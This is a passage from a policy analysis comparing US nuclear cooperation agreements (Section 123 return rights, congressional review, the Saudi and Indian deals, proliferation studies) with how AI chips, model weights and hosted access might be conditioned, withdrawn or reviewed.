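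Varadarajan saw these terms as several layers of insulation. The Indian strategist Chellaney (2007) dismissed the consultations as public relations in *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released*, and considered the right itself a dubious concept in international law. He was largely right about the consultations. The two governments must consider whether a "changed security environment" led to the dispute, which would let India argue that a Pakistani test had justified its own. But the Congressional Research Service concluded that the outcome of the consultations would not limit the American right to terminate. The payment terms are harder to dismiss, because payment is a condition of removal.

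American law is stricter about future exports to India. The Hyde Act of 2006 let the President overlook India's 1998 tests, but a new test would still trigger the Section 129 export ban unless the President waived it. Demanding the return of goods would remain optional. Nicholas Burns, who negotiated the agreement for the United States, described it in 2007 as "a choice; it is not automatic", in remarks quoted by the Carnegie Endowment.

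### Removals without a formal demand

There is no public record of the United States formally exercising the right of return. The events that trigger the right under the statute are rare. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear devices since 1978, and North Korea has ended its safeguards, but none of them had a Section 123 agreement in force at the time.

A demand for return would also be hard to carry out. After a few years of operation, a power reactor's steel vessel is radioactive and weighs several hundred tonnes, so in practice the United States could ask only for fuel and smaller equipment. It would then need somewhere to store the spent fuel, and Kerr and Nikitin note that arrangements to store foreign spent fuel in the United States require a separate congressional review. Even when partners are willing, only some material can be returned. GAO's 2011 audit *Nuclear Nonproliferation*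 reports that the United States had exported about 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, of which 12,400 kilograms, or 71 percent, did not qualify for return. The Department of Energy's removal programme could accept only material that had an approved disposal route and met its other criteria.

The United States has nevertheless used political pressure to get material removed. Canada supplied Taiwan's 40-megawatt research reactor, which began operating in 1973 and resembled the one that had made the plutonium for India's first nuclear test. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear official who had been informing the Central Intelligence Agency, left for the United States. American officials then pressed Taiwan to close the reactor. Taiwan shut it down that year, and over time the heavy water and spent fuel went to the United States.

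Taiwan had neither tested a device nor ended its safeguards, and the research reactor was not American, so a right of return would not have applied. Taiwan complied because it depended on the United States for its defence and for its power reactors, which were all of American design and supplied more than a third of its electricity. American officials could therefore threaten consequences far greater than the loss of a research reactor.

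In an emergency, a supplier can also remove the fuel it provided. In the spring of 1975, American technicians unloaded the fuel from a small research reactor at Da Lat in South Vietnam and flew it out a few days before North Vietnamese forces took the city. They left the reactor, which Vietnam restarted in the 1980s with Soviet help and fuel.

The United States did not recover the 5-megawatt research reactor it supplied to Iran, or the reactor's fuel. The reactor started up in 1967 on highly enriched uranium, and American fuel deliveries stopped after the 1979 revolution. Argentina later redesigned the core to use uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, and delivered a supply of it in 1993. When that fuel began to run low and talks on a replacement failed, Iran started enriching its own uranium to nearly 20 percent in February 2010, citing the needs of the American-supplied reactor. Enriching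 uranium to that level is most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A modern return clause would not have helped in 1979, because a revolution does not trigger the right to demand return.

When goods are not returned, the United States has to rely on safeguards, which continue after an agreement ends. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the Tehran reactor for decades after the United States stopped supplying it.

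### Taking back each form of AI supply

With **hosted access**, the recipient has nothing to return. The provider ends the service, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The main thing left to hand over is any documents or fine-tuning data the customer stored on the provider's servers, so business contracts usually cover how the customer exports its data and when the provider deletes it.

Chips are easier to ship back than a reactor, but they lose much of their value within a few years, as Nvidia brings out a new generation every year or two. Their owner may also have already used them for the work that worried the supplier. A year's notice, as in the Indian agreement, would make both problems worse. In that time, the owner of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips could complete a training run above the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

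A customer that returned only the chips would keep the model it had trained on them. To match Section 123, the supplier would also need a claim to the model's weights, just as the United States has a claim to plutonium produced in reactors it supplied.

The supplier could instead keep ownership and lease the chips, as the United States once leased uranium. A lease would give the supplier a clear legal claim and let it refuse renewal without proving a breach. The supplier would still need the host government's cooperation to enter the building and remove the chips.

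For model weights, the equivalent of return is deletion. In 2010, Perito and Tsudik described a way to check that a small device has erased its memory. The checker fills all of the memory with random data and asks for the data back. If the device returns all of it correctly, its memory had no room for anything else. A supplier could use the same idea to check that a known drive no longer holds a model, but not to find a copy on another drive.

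American regulators already order companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had trained face-recognition software on customers' pictures without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The threat of prosecution gives an American company's officers a strong reason to tell the truth, but a foreign ministry that keeps a secret copy for its intelligence service has much less to fear from an American court.

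### What published AI terms provide

The published terms mostly let the supplier stop the service without requiring the customer to return anything. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms allow either side to end the contract if the other commits a material breach and does not correct it within 30 days. Anthropic may also terminate immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service. OpenAI's consumer terms allow it to close an account for a breach of its rules, for legal reasons, or because the use could cause harm.

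Some licences for downloadable models require deletion. Meta may terminate its licence for the Llama models for any breach, and the user must then "delete and cease use of" the materials, but Meta has no right to inspect the user's computers. OpenAI, by contrast, released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright permission is irrevocable.

Government controls on chips mainly affect future supply. The Commerce Department can stop pending shipments by suspending or revoking an export licence, but this does not ordinarily give it a claim to chips already delivered. The official summaries of the Emirati and Saudi frameworks describe no procedure for termination or return. Microsoft's security agreement with G42 reportedly provides for financial penalties, at least.

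No published AI access deal makes a specific breach by a state a trigger for termination, as Section 123 does with a nuclear test. A government customer must still follow the provider's rules on use, and Microsoft has enforced such rules against a state body. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian also reported that the intelligence unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article. Microsoft could withdraw its service, but it had no right to the recordings or to anything the unit had learned from them.

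That decision concerned one customer's use of Microsoft's products. Microsoft did not have to consider whether Israel had broken a promise to the United States, and other American companies could still supply the same unit. The Section 129 ban, by contrast, applies to every American exporter of the goods it covers.

An AI clause modelled on Section 123 could use triggers as public as those in the statute, such as the seizure of a data centre or the expulsion of its auditors. Secret misuse of a model would be a poor trigger because the recipient could deny it and no neutral inspector exists to settle the dispute.

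### Disabling chips remotely

Remote disabling could replace the physical return of chips, and the supplier would not need to enter the building. Other machines can already be disabled remotely. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya, but someone had locked it remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and the chipmaker TSMC could disable ASML's most advanced lithography machines if China invaded Taiwan.

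In the simplest design, the supplier shuts down the chip by sending a signed command, but an owner could block the command by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Renewable licences avoid this problem. Each chip accepts only licences signed with the supplier's secret key, and each licence allows a certain amount of computation. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence. The operator can load the licence from a file, so the chip never has to be online. To end cooperation, the supplier stops issuing licences.

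Supporters of chip licences that expire argue that they would give chip suppliers influence similar to that of a reactor's fuel supplier, and that smuggled chips would become useless once their licences ran out. In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, announced plans for a bill to stop advanced chips from starting up without authorisation.

Nvidia strongly objects to hardware kill switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for law enforcement that the US government promoted in 1993. Researchers found weaknesses in it, and few customers wanted it. Reber distinguished such hardware from phone features that let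 owners find or wipe a lost device, because the owner controls those features.

The security objection is strongest against a shutdown command. Someone who stole the signing key could turn off chips in hospitals and banks around the world at once. With renewable licences, the thief could keep forbidden chips running but could not cancel licences that other owners already held. A long failure at the licensing office would still eventually stop everyone's chips, and owners would have to trust the supplier's government not to withhold renewals in a trade dispute. After the suspension of the American technology deal with Britain, they could reasonably fear that it would.

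Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since a customer that fears a shutdown may buy from Huawei. The objection may still be valid, because American suppliers would lose the influence that future sales give them if enough buyers left.

Chips already in use were not designed for such licences, and their owners could refuse an update that added them. Even with new chips, an owner could copy a finished model's weights before the chips were disabled and run the model on other hardware.

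## Review by Congress

The right of return and the other statutory conditions protect the United States only if its negotiators obtain them, so Congress reviews each Section 123 agreement before it takes effect. Kerr and Nikitin classify these as congressional-executive agreements rather than treaties. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but an ordinary nuclear agreement takes effect unless Congress acts to stop it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

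### The 90-day procedure

The State Department first writes a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which explains how the agreement meets the nine requirements. The statement is public, but it has a classified annex that the department prepares in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. The President must also determine in writing that the agreement will promote American defence and security and will not put them at unreasonable risk.

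Congress then has 90 days of continuous session to review the agreement. For the first 30, the President consults the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. When the 60 days for Congress as a whole begin, each house automatically receives a joint resolution on the agreement, and the two committees hold hearings and recommend how to vote. A committee that has not reported after 45 days loses control of the resolution, which can then go to the full house under expedited rules, so a chairman who supports the agreement cannot prevent a vote by doing nothing.

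The 90 days include weekends and exclude only days when either house has adjourned for more than three days under a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without sending it to the President. If a two-year Congress ends before the count is complete, the count restarts in the next Congress. Kerr and Nikitin report that in 2010 the House passed a bill to approve a renewed agreement with Australia in case the session ran out of days, though the session turned out to be long enough. In 2016 Congress approved Norway's agreement by statute because that year's session might have been too short.

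An agreement that meets all nine requirements goes ahead if Congress does nothing, because Congress already accepted those minimum terms when it wrote them into the Atomic Energy Act. If the President exempts an agreement from a requirement, Congress has not accepted its terms in advance, so the agreement fails unless a joint resolution of approval becomes law before the 60 days end.

### INS v. Chadha

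Congress once had a much stronger way to stop an agreement. Under the 1978 Act, it could reject one by concurrent resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house and which the President could not veto. Many laws of that period gave Congress a similar power, known as the legislative veto.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto. The House of Representatives had used one to overrule immigration authorities who let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed his visa. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President. A concurrent resolution passes both houses but doesn't go to the President. In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution in Section 123 with a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

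Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. In that case, 34 senators can save a nuclear agreement by sustaining the President's veto, whereas a treaty needs the support of 67.

Congress removed some concurrent resolution provisions from the Atomic Energy Act but kept one that applies when the President authorises an export that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has refused, as Carter did for Tarapur. Kerr and Nikitin warn that using it now could invite a legal challenge. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 also provides for a concurrent resolution and has the same legal problem. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* reports that in November 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to reject a concurrent resolution directing the President to end hostilities with Iran. Senator Thom Tillis, who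 had supported an earlier measure, dismissed this one as "just a statement from Congress" because it would not go to the President.

### The Saudi agreement before Congress

Before the review of the Saudi agreement could begin, the President had to send Congress a justification and then wait 90 days to submit the proliferation assessment. The 2020 defence law required this because Saudi Arabia has no Additional Protocol. No President had used this procedure before, according to Just Security's *How Congress Should Judge a Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. The administration sent the justification in November 2025, so the 90 days had passed long before the two governments signed.

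| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | President Trump signs the security determination |
| 20 and 22 July | The American and Saudi energy ministers sign the agreement |
| 24 August | The administration sends the agreement to Congress |
| 15 October | Senators Merkley and Markey introduce a resolution of disapproval |
| 29 November | The Senate can vote on the resolution after this date |
| 14 December | The agreement can take effect after this date unless Congress blocks it |

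These dates fit the statutory timetable. The period from 15 October to 14 December is 60 days, and the committee's 45 days end on 29 November, which leaves about two weeks for a vote. The review takes 112 calendar days from submission, so about three weeks did not count toward the required 90 days, probably because of the summer recess. It ends only 20 days before the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. If the administration had submitted the agreement two months later, the 90 days would not have ended by then, and the count would have begun again under the Democrats, who won both houses in the November elections.

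According to the Arms Control Association (2026), the public assessment given to Congress acknowledges "concerning public statements" by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would develop a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. The assessment also says that the kingdom lacks comprehensive export controls, but still concludes that the agreement has strong nonproliferation terms. The Arms Control Association objects that the assessment does not explain why Saudi Arabia refuses the Additional Protocol.

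The administration also sent two side letters and classified both. Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, quoted in a CNN report carried by KQ2, said that traditionally only the annex to the assessment is classified. An official had described the letters as "commercially or otherwise sensitive". In September, several senior Democratic senators and two Republicans, John Kennedy and Rand Paul, asked the administration to declassify the letters, but it declined.

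Members of Congress can read the letters and so can cast an informed vote, but the secrecy keeps outside experts from checking the terms and makes it hard for senators to explain their votes. Jeff Merkley told the Associated Press (published by WPXI) that he had read the letters and saw no reason to keep them secret, but could not discuss why. If press accounts are right, the letters cover what happens after the enrichment study, which is among the most disputed parts of the deal.

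Opposition to the agreement has come mainly from Democrats. ABC News' *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reported that House Democrats announced their own measure against it in September. *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from Senator Jeff Merkley's office, argues that Iran would reject any future limit on its own programme that Saudi Arabia had not accepted. John Barrasso, a Republican, also warned that the deal could make it harder to persuade Iran to give up enrichment.

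Two prominent Republicans had wanted stricter terms. As a senator, Marco Rubio, now Secretary of State, wrote a bill with Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing. It did not pass, and in 2026 Rubio recommended an agreement that requires neither. Jim Risch, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called for the gold standard in November 2025, but a year later he was urging doubtful Republicans to support the deal.

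As of 4 December, the Senate had not voted. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had been calling senators, including Chris Coons, the committee's incoming Democratic chairman, according to a later version of the Associated Press report published by ETV Bharat. The resolution needed a simple majority in the Senate, where aides from both parties expected a close vote. It would also have to pass the Republican-controlled House, and the aides doubted that Congress could override a veto.

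Cooperation may not begin as soon as the review ends. Merkley pointed out that the two governments had not yet exchanged several documents required for the agreement to take effect. The Straits Times reports that he and Markey plan to seek further restrictions under the new Congress. AGSI notes that Congress can influence implementation through legislation, oversight and the budget. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Congress used the budget this way through the 2025 fiscal year, limiting the use of certain funds to support nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia unless the kingdom accepted stricter safeguards or gave up enrichment and reprocessing.

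### Conditions on India and China

India could not meet the second of the nine requirements, because it keeps its weapons facilities outside IAEA safeguards. Congress dealt with India in two statutes, although the Bush administration could have negotiated an agreement, exempted it from that requirement and asked Congress to approve it.

The Hyde Act, which became law on 18 December 2006, let the President waive several provisions of the Atomic Energy Act for India. It required him to certify that certain conditions had been met before the agreement could proceed. For example, India had to give the IAEA a credible plan for separating its civil and military facilities and make substantial progress towards an Additional Protocol. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also had to agree to an exception for India, which it did in September 2008.

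President Bush sent Congress the required certification for India's agreement on 10 September 2008, when too few days remained for the usual review. Congress passed a second statute to approve the agreement, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate, and Bush signed it on 8 October. The agreement therefore had much more explicit support in Congress than most. The second statute also requires the President to keep the two foreign affairs committees "fully and currently informed" of negotiations on any new nuclear agreement. However, The Straits Times reports that Trump's announcement of the Saudi deal surprised members of Congress, though an administration official said the administration had consulted a bipartisan group during the review.

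China's 1985 agreement needed no exemption because China was a recognised nuclear-weapon state, and it would have taken effect if Congress had done nothing. Congress instead passed a joint resolution that approved the agreement but required presidential certifications. That requirement, together with the sanctions after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, delayed export licences until 1998. During the delay, China joined the NPT in 1992 and promised the United States in 1997 not to begin new nuclear cooperation with Iran.

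The conditions on licences contributed to these changes by giving American negotiators something to offer in return, though China also wanted better relations with Washington and access to foreign reactors. The conditions also avoided the problem that *Chadha* had created. President Reagan would have vetoed a resolution to block his own agreement, but he was willing to sign one that approved it with conditions.

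### What review achieves when Congress rarely blocks

Congress has never enacted a resolution of disapproval against a Section 123 agreement. A critic could conclude that the review is a formality. The Saudi case gives this view some support, because the administration dropped two conditions that members of both parties had wanted.

The review can still matter when circumstances change. President Bush submitted an agreement with Russia in May 2008 but withdrew it that September after Russia's war with Georgia. President Obama resubmitted it in 2010, and it took effect in January 2011. Without the waiting period, the agreement would already have been in force when the war began.

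Congressional review also makes an administration explain its choices in public. In the justification required by the 2020 law, the Trump administration offered the bilateral safeguards agreement as a substitute for the Additional Protocol. The administration might have negotiated that agreement anyway, but it needed something to offer senators who considered ordinary IAEA inspections too weak. Congress then received the full text of both agreements, and critics could point to specific gaps, such as the lack of access to undeclared sites.

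These effects are weaker than those of a power to approve or reject, and they depend on the administration caring what Congress thinks. A President with a loyal party in Congress can accept months of criticism if he expects to win in the end.

### The AI partnership of November 2025

The United States and Saudi Arabia announced their AI memorandum on the day they declared their nuclear negotiations complete. The memorandum needed no assessment, presidential determination or waiting period, and Congress did not vote on it. The Commerce Department authorised chips for Humain one day after the announcement, whereas an American reactor company would have to wait almost 13 months before it could receive an export licence under the new nuclear agreement.

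The difference comes from the agreements' legal form. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2024, when discussing earlier proposals for a wider American–Saudi deal, that Congress follows different procedures for treaties, nuclear agreements, trade agreements and executive agreements. The law sets the form of a nuclear agreement, but the two governments could choose a memorandum for AI and so avoid a review.

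Congress has some right to see such documents. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the Secretary of State to send it the text of international agreements other than treaties. Administrations could avoid this by making an arrangement non-binding, so in 2022 Congress extended the Act to non-binding instruments that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or that a leader of either foreign affairs committee requests in writing. The Secretary must report these monthly, and the State Department must publish most of them within about four months.

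A partnership that makes large exports of advanced chips possible would seem to meet the test of significance. But Congress receives the report only after the governments have concluded the arrangement, and it gets no waiting period or special vote. The Act also applies only to arrangements made by the US government, so it does not cover OpenAI's agreement with Malta, for example.

Chip export licences are even less visible to Congress, although the leaders of the responsible committees can ask the Commerce Department about them. A senator who learns of a licence this way can question officials or introduce a bill, but the exporter can ship the chips in the meantime.

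### Borrowing from arms-sale review

American arms sales offer another model, because Congress reviews them individually. The President must notify Congress before concluding a large sale, usually 30 days ahead, or 15 days for NATO members and a few other close partners. Congress can block a sale by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution, as with nuclear agreements. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

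In June 2025 the Senate defeated resolutions against arms sales to Qatar and the Emirates by 56 votes to 39. Jewish Insider's *Bipartisan Senate group votes down resolutions to stop Qatar, UAE arms sales* (2025) reports that Senator Chris Murphy, who led the effort, also accused the Emiratis of seeking sensitive semiconductor technology that China could compromise. Congress had no vote on the AI framework that the US and Emirati governments had announced the month before, but the arms sales gave Murphy a chance to raise the issue on the Senate floor.

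Arms-sale review also has an informal stage, which often matters more than the final vote. By custom, the State Department shows a proposed sale to the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees before formally notifying Congress, and usually waits if one of them objects. Such objections delayed a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey until January 2024, when Turkey approved Sweden's membership of NATO. No law requires the administration to wait, and it sometimes goes ahead despite an objection.

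Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, after Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress before licensing exports of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, and Congress would have 30 days to block the licence by joint resolution. The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, but it still had to pass both houses. It will lapse if it has not become law by 3 January 2027.

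The bill would not create an AI version of Section 123. It covers shipments to adversaries, whereas nuclear agreements mostly govern trade with friendly countries. It would not cover chips for Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, and it would ease some exports by trusted American companies to other countries. The President could also veto a resolution against a sale to China.

A second bill, the SAFE Chips Act, avoids that difficulty by writing the limit into law. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons introduced it in December 2025. For 30 months, the Commerce Department would have to refuse licences to sell China, Russia, Iran or North Korea any chips more advanced than those they could already buy. After that, officials would have to brief Congress a month before changing the rules. The President could veto the bill, but once it became law he would need Congress to change it. In this respect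 it is closer to the nine requirements in Section 123 than to arms-sale review.

Here is how much control each procedure gives Congress:

| Procedure | What Congress receives | Waiting period | How Congress can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Section 123 agreement | Full text and proliferation assessment | 90 days of continuous session | Joint resolution of disapproval |
| Exempted Section 123 agreement | Full text and proliferation assessment | 90 days of continuous session | By not approving it |
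| Large arms sale | Notice of the sale | Usually 15 or 30 days | Joint resolution of disapproval |
| Significant non-binding instrument | Text, after the event | None | New legislation |
| Chip export licence | Information on request | None | New legislation |
| Chip licence under the AI OVERWATCH Act, if enacted | Notice of the licence | 30 days | Joint resolution of disapproval |

General export rules, as opposed to individual licences, fall under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Before a new rule takes effect, the agency must send it to both houses and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and Congress can overturn it by joint resolution. When an agency announces a policy without treating it as a rule, members can ask GAO whether the Act applies. In May 2026 GAO issued a ruling on the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department had stopped enforcing a year earlier without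 formally repealing it. GAO can make a vote possible in such cases, but it cannot make the department enforce a rule. The Act does not apply to a memorandum with a foreign government, so it would not have given Congress a vote on the Saudi partnership.

### Whether 90 days would be too long for AI

Supporters of review can argue that AI deals need it more than nuclear agreements do, because no statute specifies what AI deals must contain. The nine requirements apply to a nuclear agreement even if Congress never sees it, but without review, nothing guarantees that an AI framework includes inspections or limits on resale. Review would also help the recipient, because the next administration would find it harder to abandon a framework that had been through Congress, especially if Congress had voted to approve it.

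The main objection is that review would be too slow to keep up with new models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. If Congress had begun a 90-day review of an agreement to supply GPT-5.1 on the day of its release, the model would have been out of date before the review ended. A customer might buy from a Chinese company instead of waiting. Members of Congress would also have to judge the risks of a new model while specialists were still testing it.

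This is a good argument against reviewing each model, but Congress reviews a Section 123 agreement as a framework that usually lasts 30 years, and individual shipments then need only licences. An AI framework could likewise state who may use the technology, who may inspect it and what would end the supply, without naming a model, so the provider could release new models without returning to Congress. Physical projects could tolerate the delay even more easily. The first part of Stargate UAE is planned for completion at the end of 2026, about 19 months after its announcement, so a three-month review could have run alongside the early construction.

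A 30-year term would be far too long for limits on chips or training runs, which officials would need to adjust every few years. Congress could let officials tighten a limit immediately but require a short review before they relaxed it. It could also give the whole framework a term of perhaps three to five years, so that both governments would have to justify renewing it with newer evidence.

Some cases would still be too urgent for any waiting period, such as giving an ally a model to find flaws in its power grid during a cyberattack. Arms-sale law has an exception for emergencies. In 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency over Iran and used the exception to approve 22 sales, worth about $8 billion, to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan without the usual review, even though some of the weapons were not due for delivery for many months. An AI law could limit this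 kind of abuse by making emergency access expire after 30 days unless the administration submitted it for review. That would work for hosted models, which the provider can switch off, but not for chips or weights that the recipient already holds.

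## Whether conditional supply restrains the recipient

Even conditions that Congress has examined closely may fail to influence the recipient. For them to work, the recipient has to want the supply and be unable to get it elsewhere on easier terms. The supplier must also be likely to notice cheating, and the recipient must expect to lose more from discovery than it could gain by cheating. A government that weighs only costs and benefits will keep its promise if

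p × L > G

where p is the chance of discovery, L is what the recipient loses when the supplier cuts it off, and G is the gain from cheating. If the chance of discovery is one in two, the loss has to be worth more than twice the gain. A rival seller that could replace three-quarters of the supply would reduce the loss to a quarter of its size, however firm the first supplier's threats.

Civil supply can also increase the gain from cheating, because it provides training and equipment that make a weapon quicker and cheaper to build. Political scientists disagree about whether this effect outweighs the restraint.

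### Civil assistance and weapons programmes

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof" and that the United States and other suppliers should reconsider how much they provide.

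Fuhrmann's data cover agreements by all suppliers, whether or not they led to a reactor, so they cannot isolate the effect of the conditions in American agreements. His 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, separated the agreements by type and found that those concerning nuclear energy were also associated with a higher likelihood that the recipient would seek nuclear weapons.

In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig linked proliferation to a narrower category, sensitive assistance, which includes bomb designs and technology for enrichment and reprocessing. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar link in 2014 for the IAEA's technical aid related to the fuel cycle. In introducing that study, Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) point out that governments with nuclear technology are therefore not the only source of help for a country that wants a bomb.

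Kroenig was also one of four scholars who responded to Fuhrmann, himself a participant in the exchange, in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's and Fuhrmann's findings have different practical implications for suppliers. If the danger comes mainly from sensitive assistance, a supplier can sell reactors and withhold enrichment plants, which is roughly what Section 123 encourages. But almost anything a supplier provides adds to the risk if ordinary training and research reactors are also dangerous.

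In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) asked whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek weapons. He compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000, using another scholar's judgement of when each weapons programme began. The table gives his results, with the number of programmes calculated from his percentages.

| Meaning of "energy programme" | Weapons programmes begun with one | Weapons programmes begun without one |
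|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 1 in 592 country-years (0.17%) | 14 in 5,606 country-years (0.25%) |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 4 in 780 country-years (0.51%) | 11 in 5,418 country-years (0.20%) |

On the broader definition, countries with an energy programme were more than twice as likely to start seeking weapons in a given year, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. However, these countries also tended to be richer and more industrial. When Miller took economic and industrial capacity into account, their odds were only about 40 percent higher, which was far from significant. Industrial capacity itself multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of Miller's nine models, energy programmes were associated with lower odds of seeking weapons, but none of the nine results was significant.

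The results depend on very few events. One of the four weapons programmes that began alongside an energy programme was Iran's, which started during the Iran–Iraq War, when work on the country's power reactor had stopped. Without Iran, the raw difference is clearly not statistically significant. With so little data, the analysis could easily miss a moderate effect, as Miller acknowledges, so his figures are mainly evidence against a large one.

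Success rates were also similar. Of the countries that sought weapons after 1954, four of the nine with an energy programme obtained them, compared with three of the eight without one. North Korea is hard to classify because a US-led consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there before the country's first nuclear test. Counting it among the countries with an energy programme would change the rates to five in ten with a programme and two in seven without.

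Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they studied different kinds of supply. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Those countries could gain knowledge without acquiring an industry that a cut-off would hurt. A country that gets half its electricity from imported reactor fuel also gains knowledge, but it would lose much more in a cut-off.

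Counting weapons programmes misses some risks. Twenty-one countries have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. Miller considers this imperfect but tolerable, since a country without weapons cannot start a nuclear war. A state that owned a large cluster of AI chips but had not trained a frontier model on it would be in a similar position, though it might need only a few months to train one.

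### How the choice of recipients affects the results

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, used the same set of agreements to study who received help. Suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and democratic suppliers also favoured other democracies. He found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided their choices.

How states come to receive civil nuclear help could distort the results in either direction. A close ally of the United States may not want a bomb because it already has American protection, which would make supply look safer than it is. A country that shares an enemy with the United States may want a bomb because it has a dangerous neighbour, which would make supply look more dangerous than it is. A government that has secretly decided to build a bomb may also ask for civil help because it is useful for the project.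 In that case the plan for a bomb led to the assistance, even though the assistance appears first in the records.

Miller tried to allow for these problems. He accounted for alliances, rivalries and recent military disputes, and compared each country's reactors with its weapons decisions a year later. He also looked for cases in which suppliers had refused reactors to dangerous customers, since such refusals would make energy programmes look harmless. He found attempts to stop Libya and Iran, but only the one against Libya succeeded, and both countries had already begun weapons programmes. These checks cannot show what a government privately intended.

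The same difficulty will arise with AI. The states with AI access deals include Norway, South Korea, Britain and Malta, which are unlikely to attack American interests whatever the terms of their deals. If none of them has misused American models by 2036, the conditions may be only a small part of the reason.

### CIRUS

India's CIRUS reactor is the best-known case in which civil supply led to a bomb. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Canada agreed in 1955 to supply the 40-megawatt research reactor. The United States provided 21 tons of heavy water for it in February 1956.

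Heavy water slows neutrons down while absorbing very few of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. India could therefore make fuel from its own uranium and did not need enriched fuel from abroad. It could also remove the fuel after a short time, before the kinds of plutonium that complicate bomb design had built up. Such a reactor makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces for a day. If CIRUS ran at full power for 250 days a year, it would make

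40 × 250 × 0.9 g = 9,000 g = 9 kg

That is slightly more than the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

India had promised to use the CIRUS reactor and the heavy water for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier had secured the right to inspect. In the mid-1960s India opened its own reprocessing plant at the reactor's site in Trombay, near Bombay. It used plutonium from CIRUS in the 1974 test and called the explosion peaceful.

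Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but CIRUS kept running until 2010. The United States continued to send fuel for the separate power station at Tarapur until 1980. India then had limited access to foreign reactors and fuel until the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for it in 2008. The penalty was substantial, but much of it came years after the test, and it ended even though India had kept its weapons.

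A modern Section 123 agreement would have prohibited the explosion and required inspections, but it would not have made the reactor depend on imported fuel. A recipient can likewise keep using model weights, or chips sold to it outright, after breaking its promises.

CIRUS also helps explain why the two main studies differ. It was a research reactor, so it falls within Fuhrmann's idea of dangerous assistance but outside Miller's definition of an energy programme.

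### How much the recipient wants the supply

A supplier has the most leverage over a government whose economic plans depend on the supply. In the 1970s Taiwan imported more than 80 percent of its energy, mostly as oil, and saw nuclear power as the way to reduce that dependence. South Korea started building its first nuclear power station around the time of the 1973 oil crisis. Both governments wanted American reactors and fuel for reasons unrelated to weapons, and those reasons made a threat to withhold supply effective.

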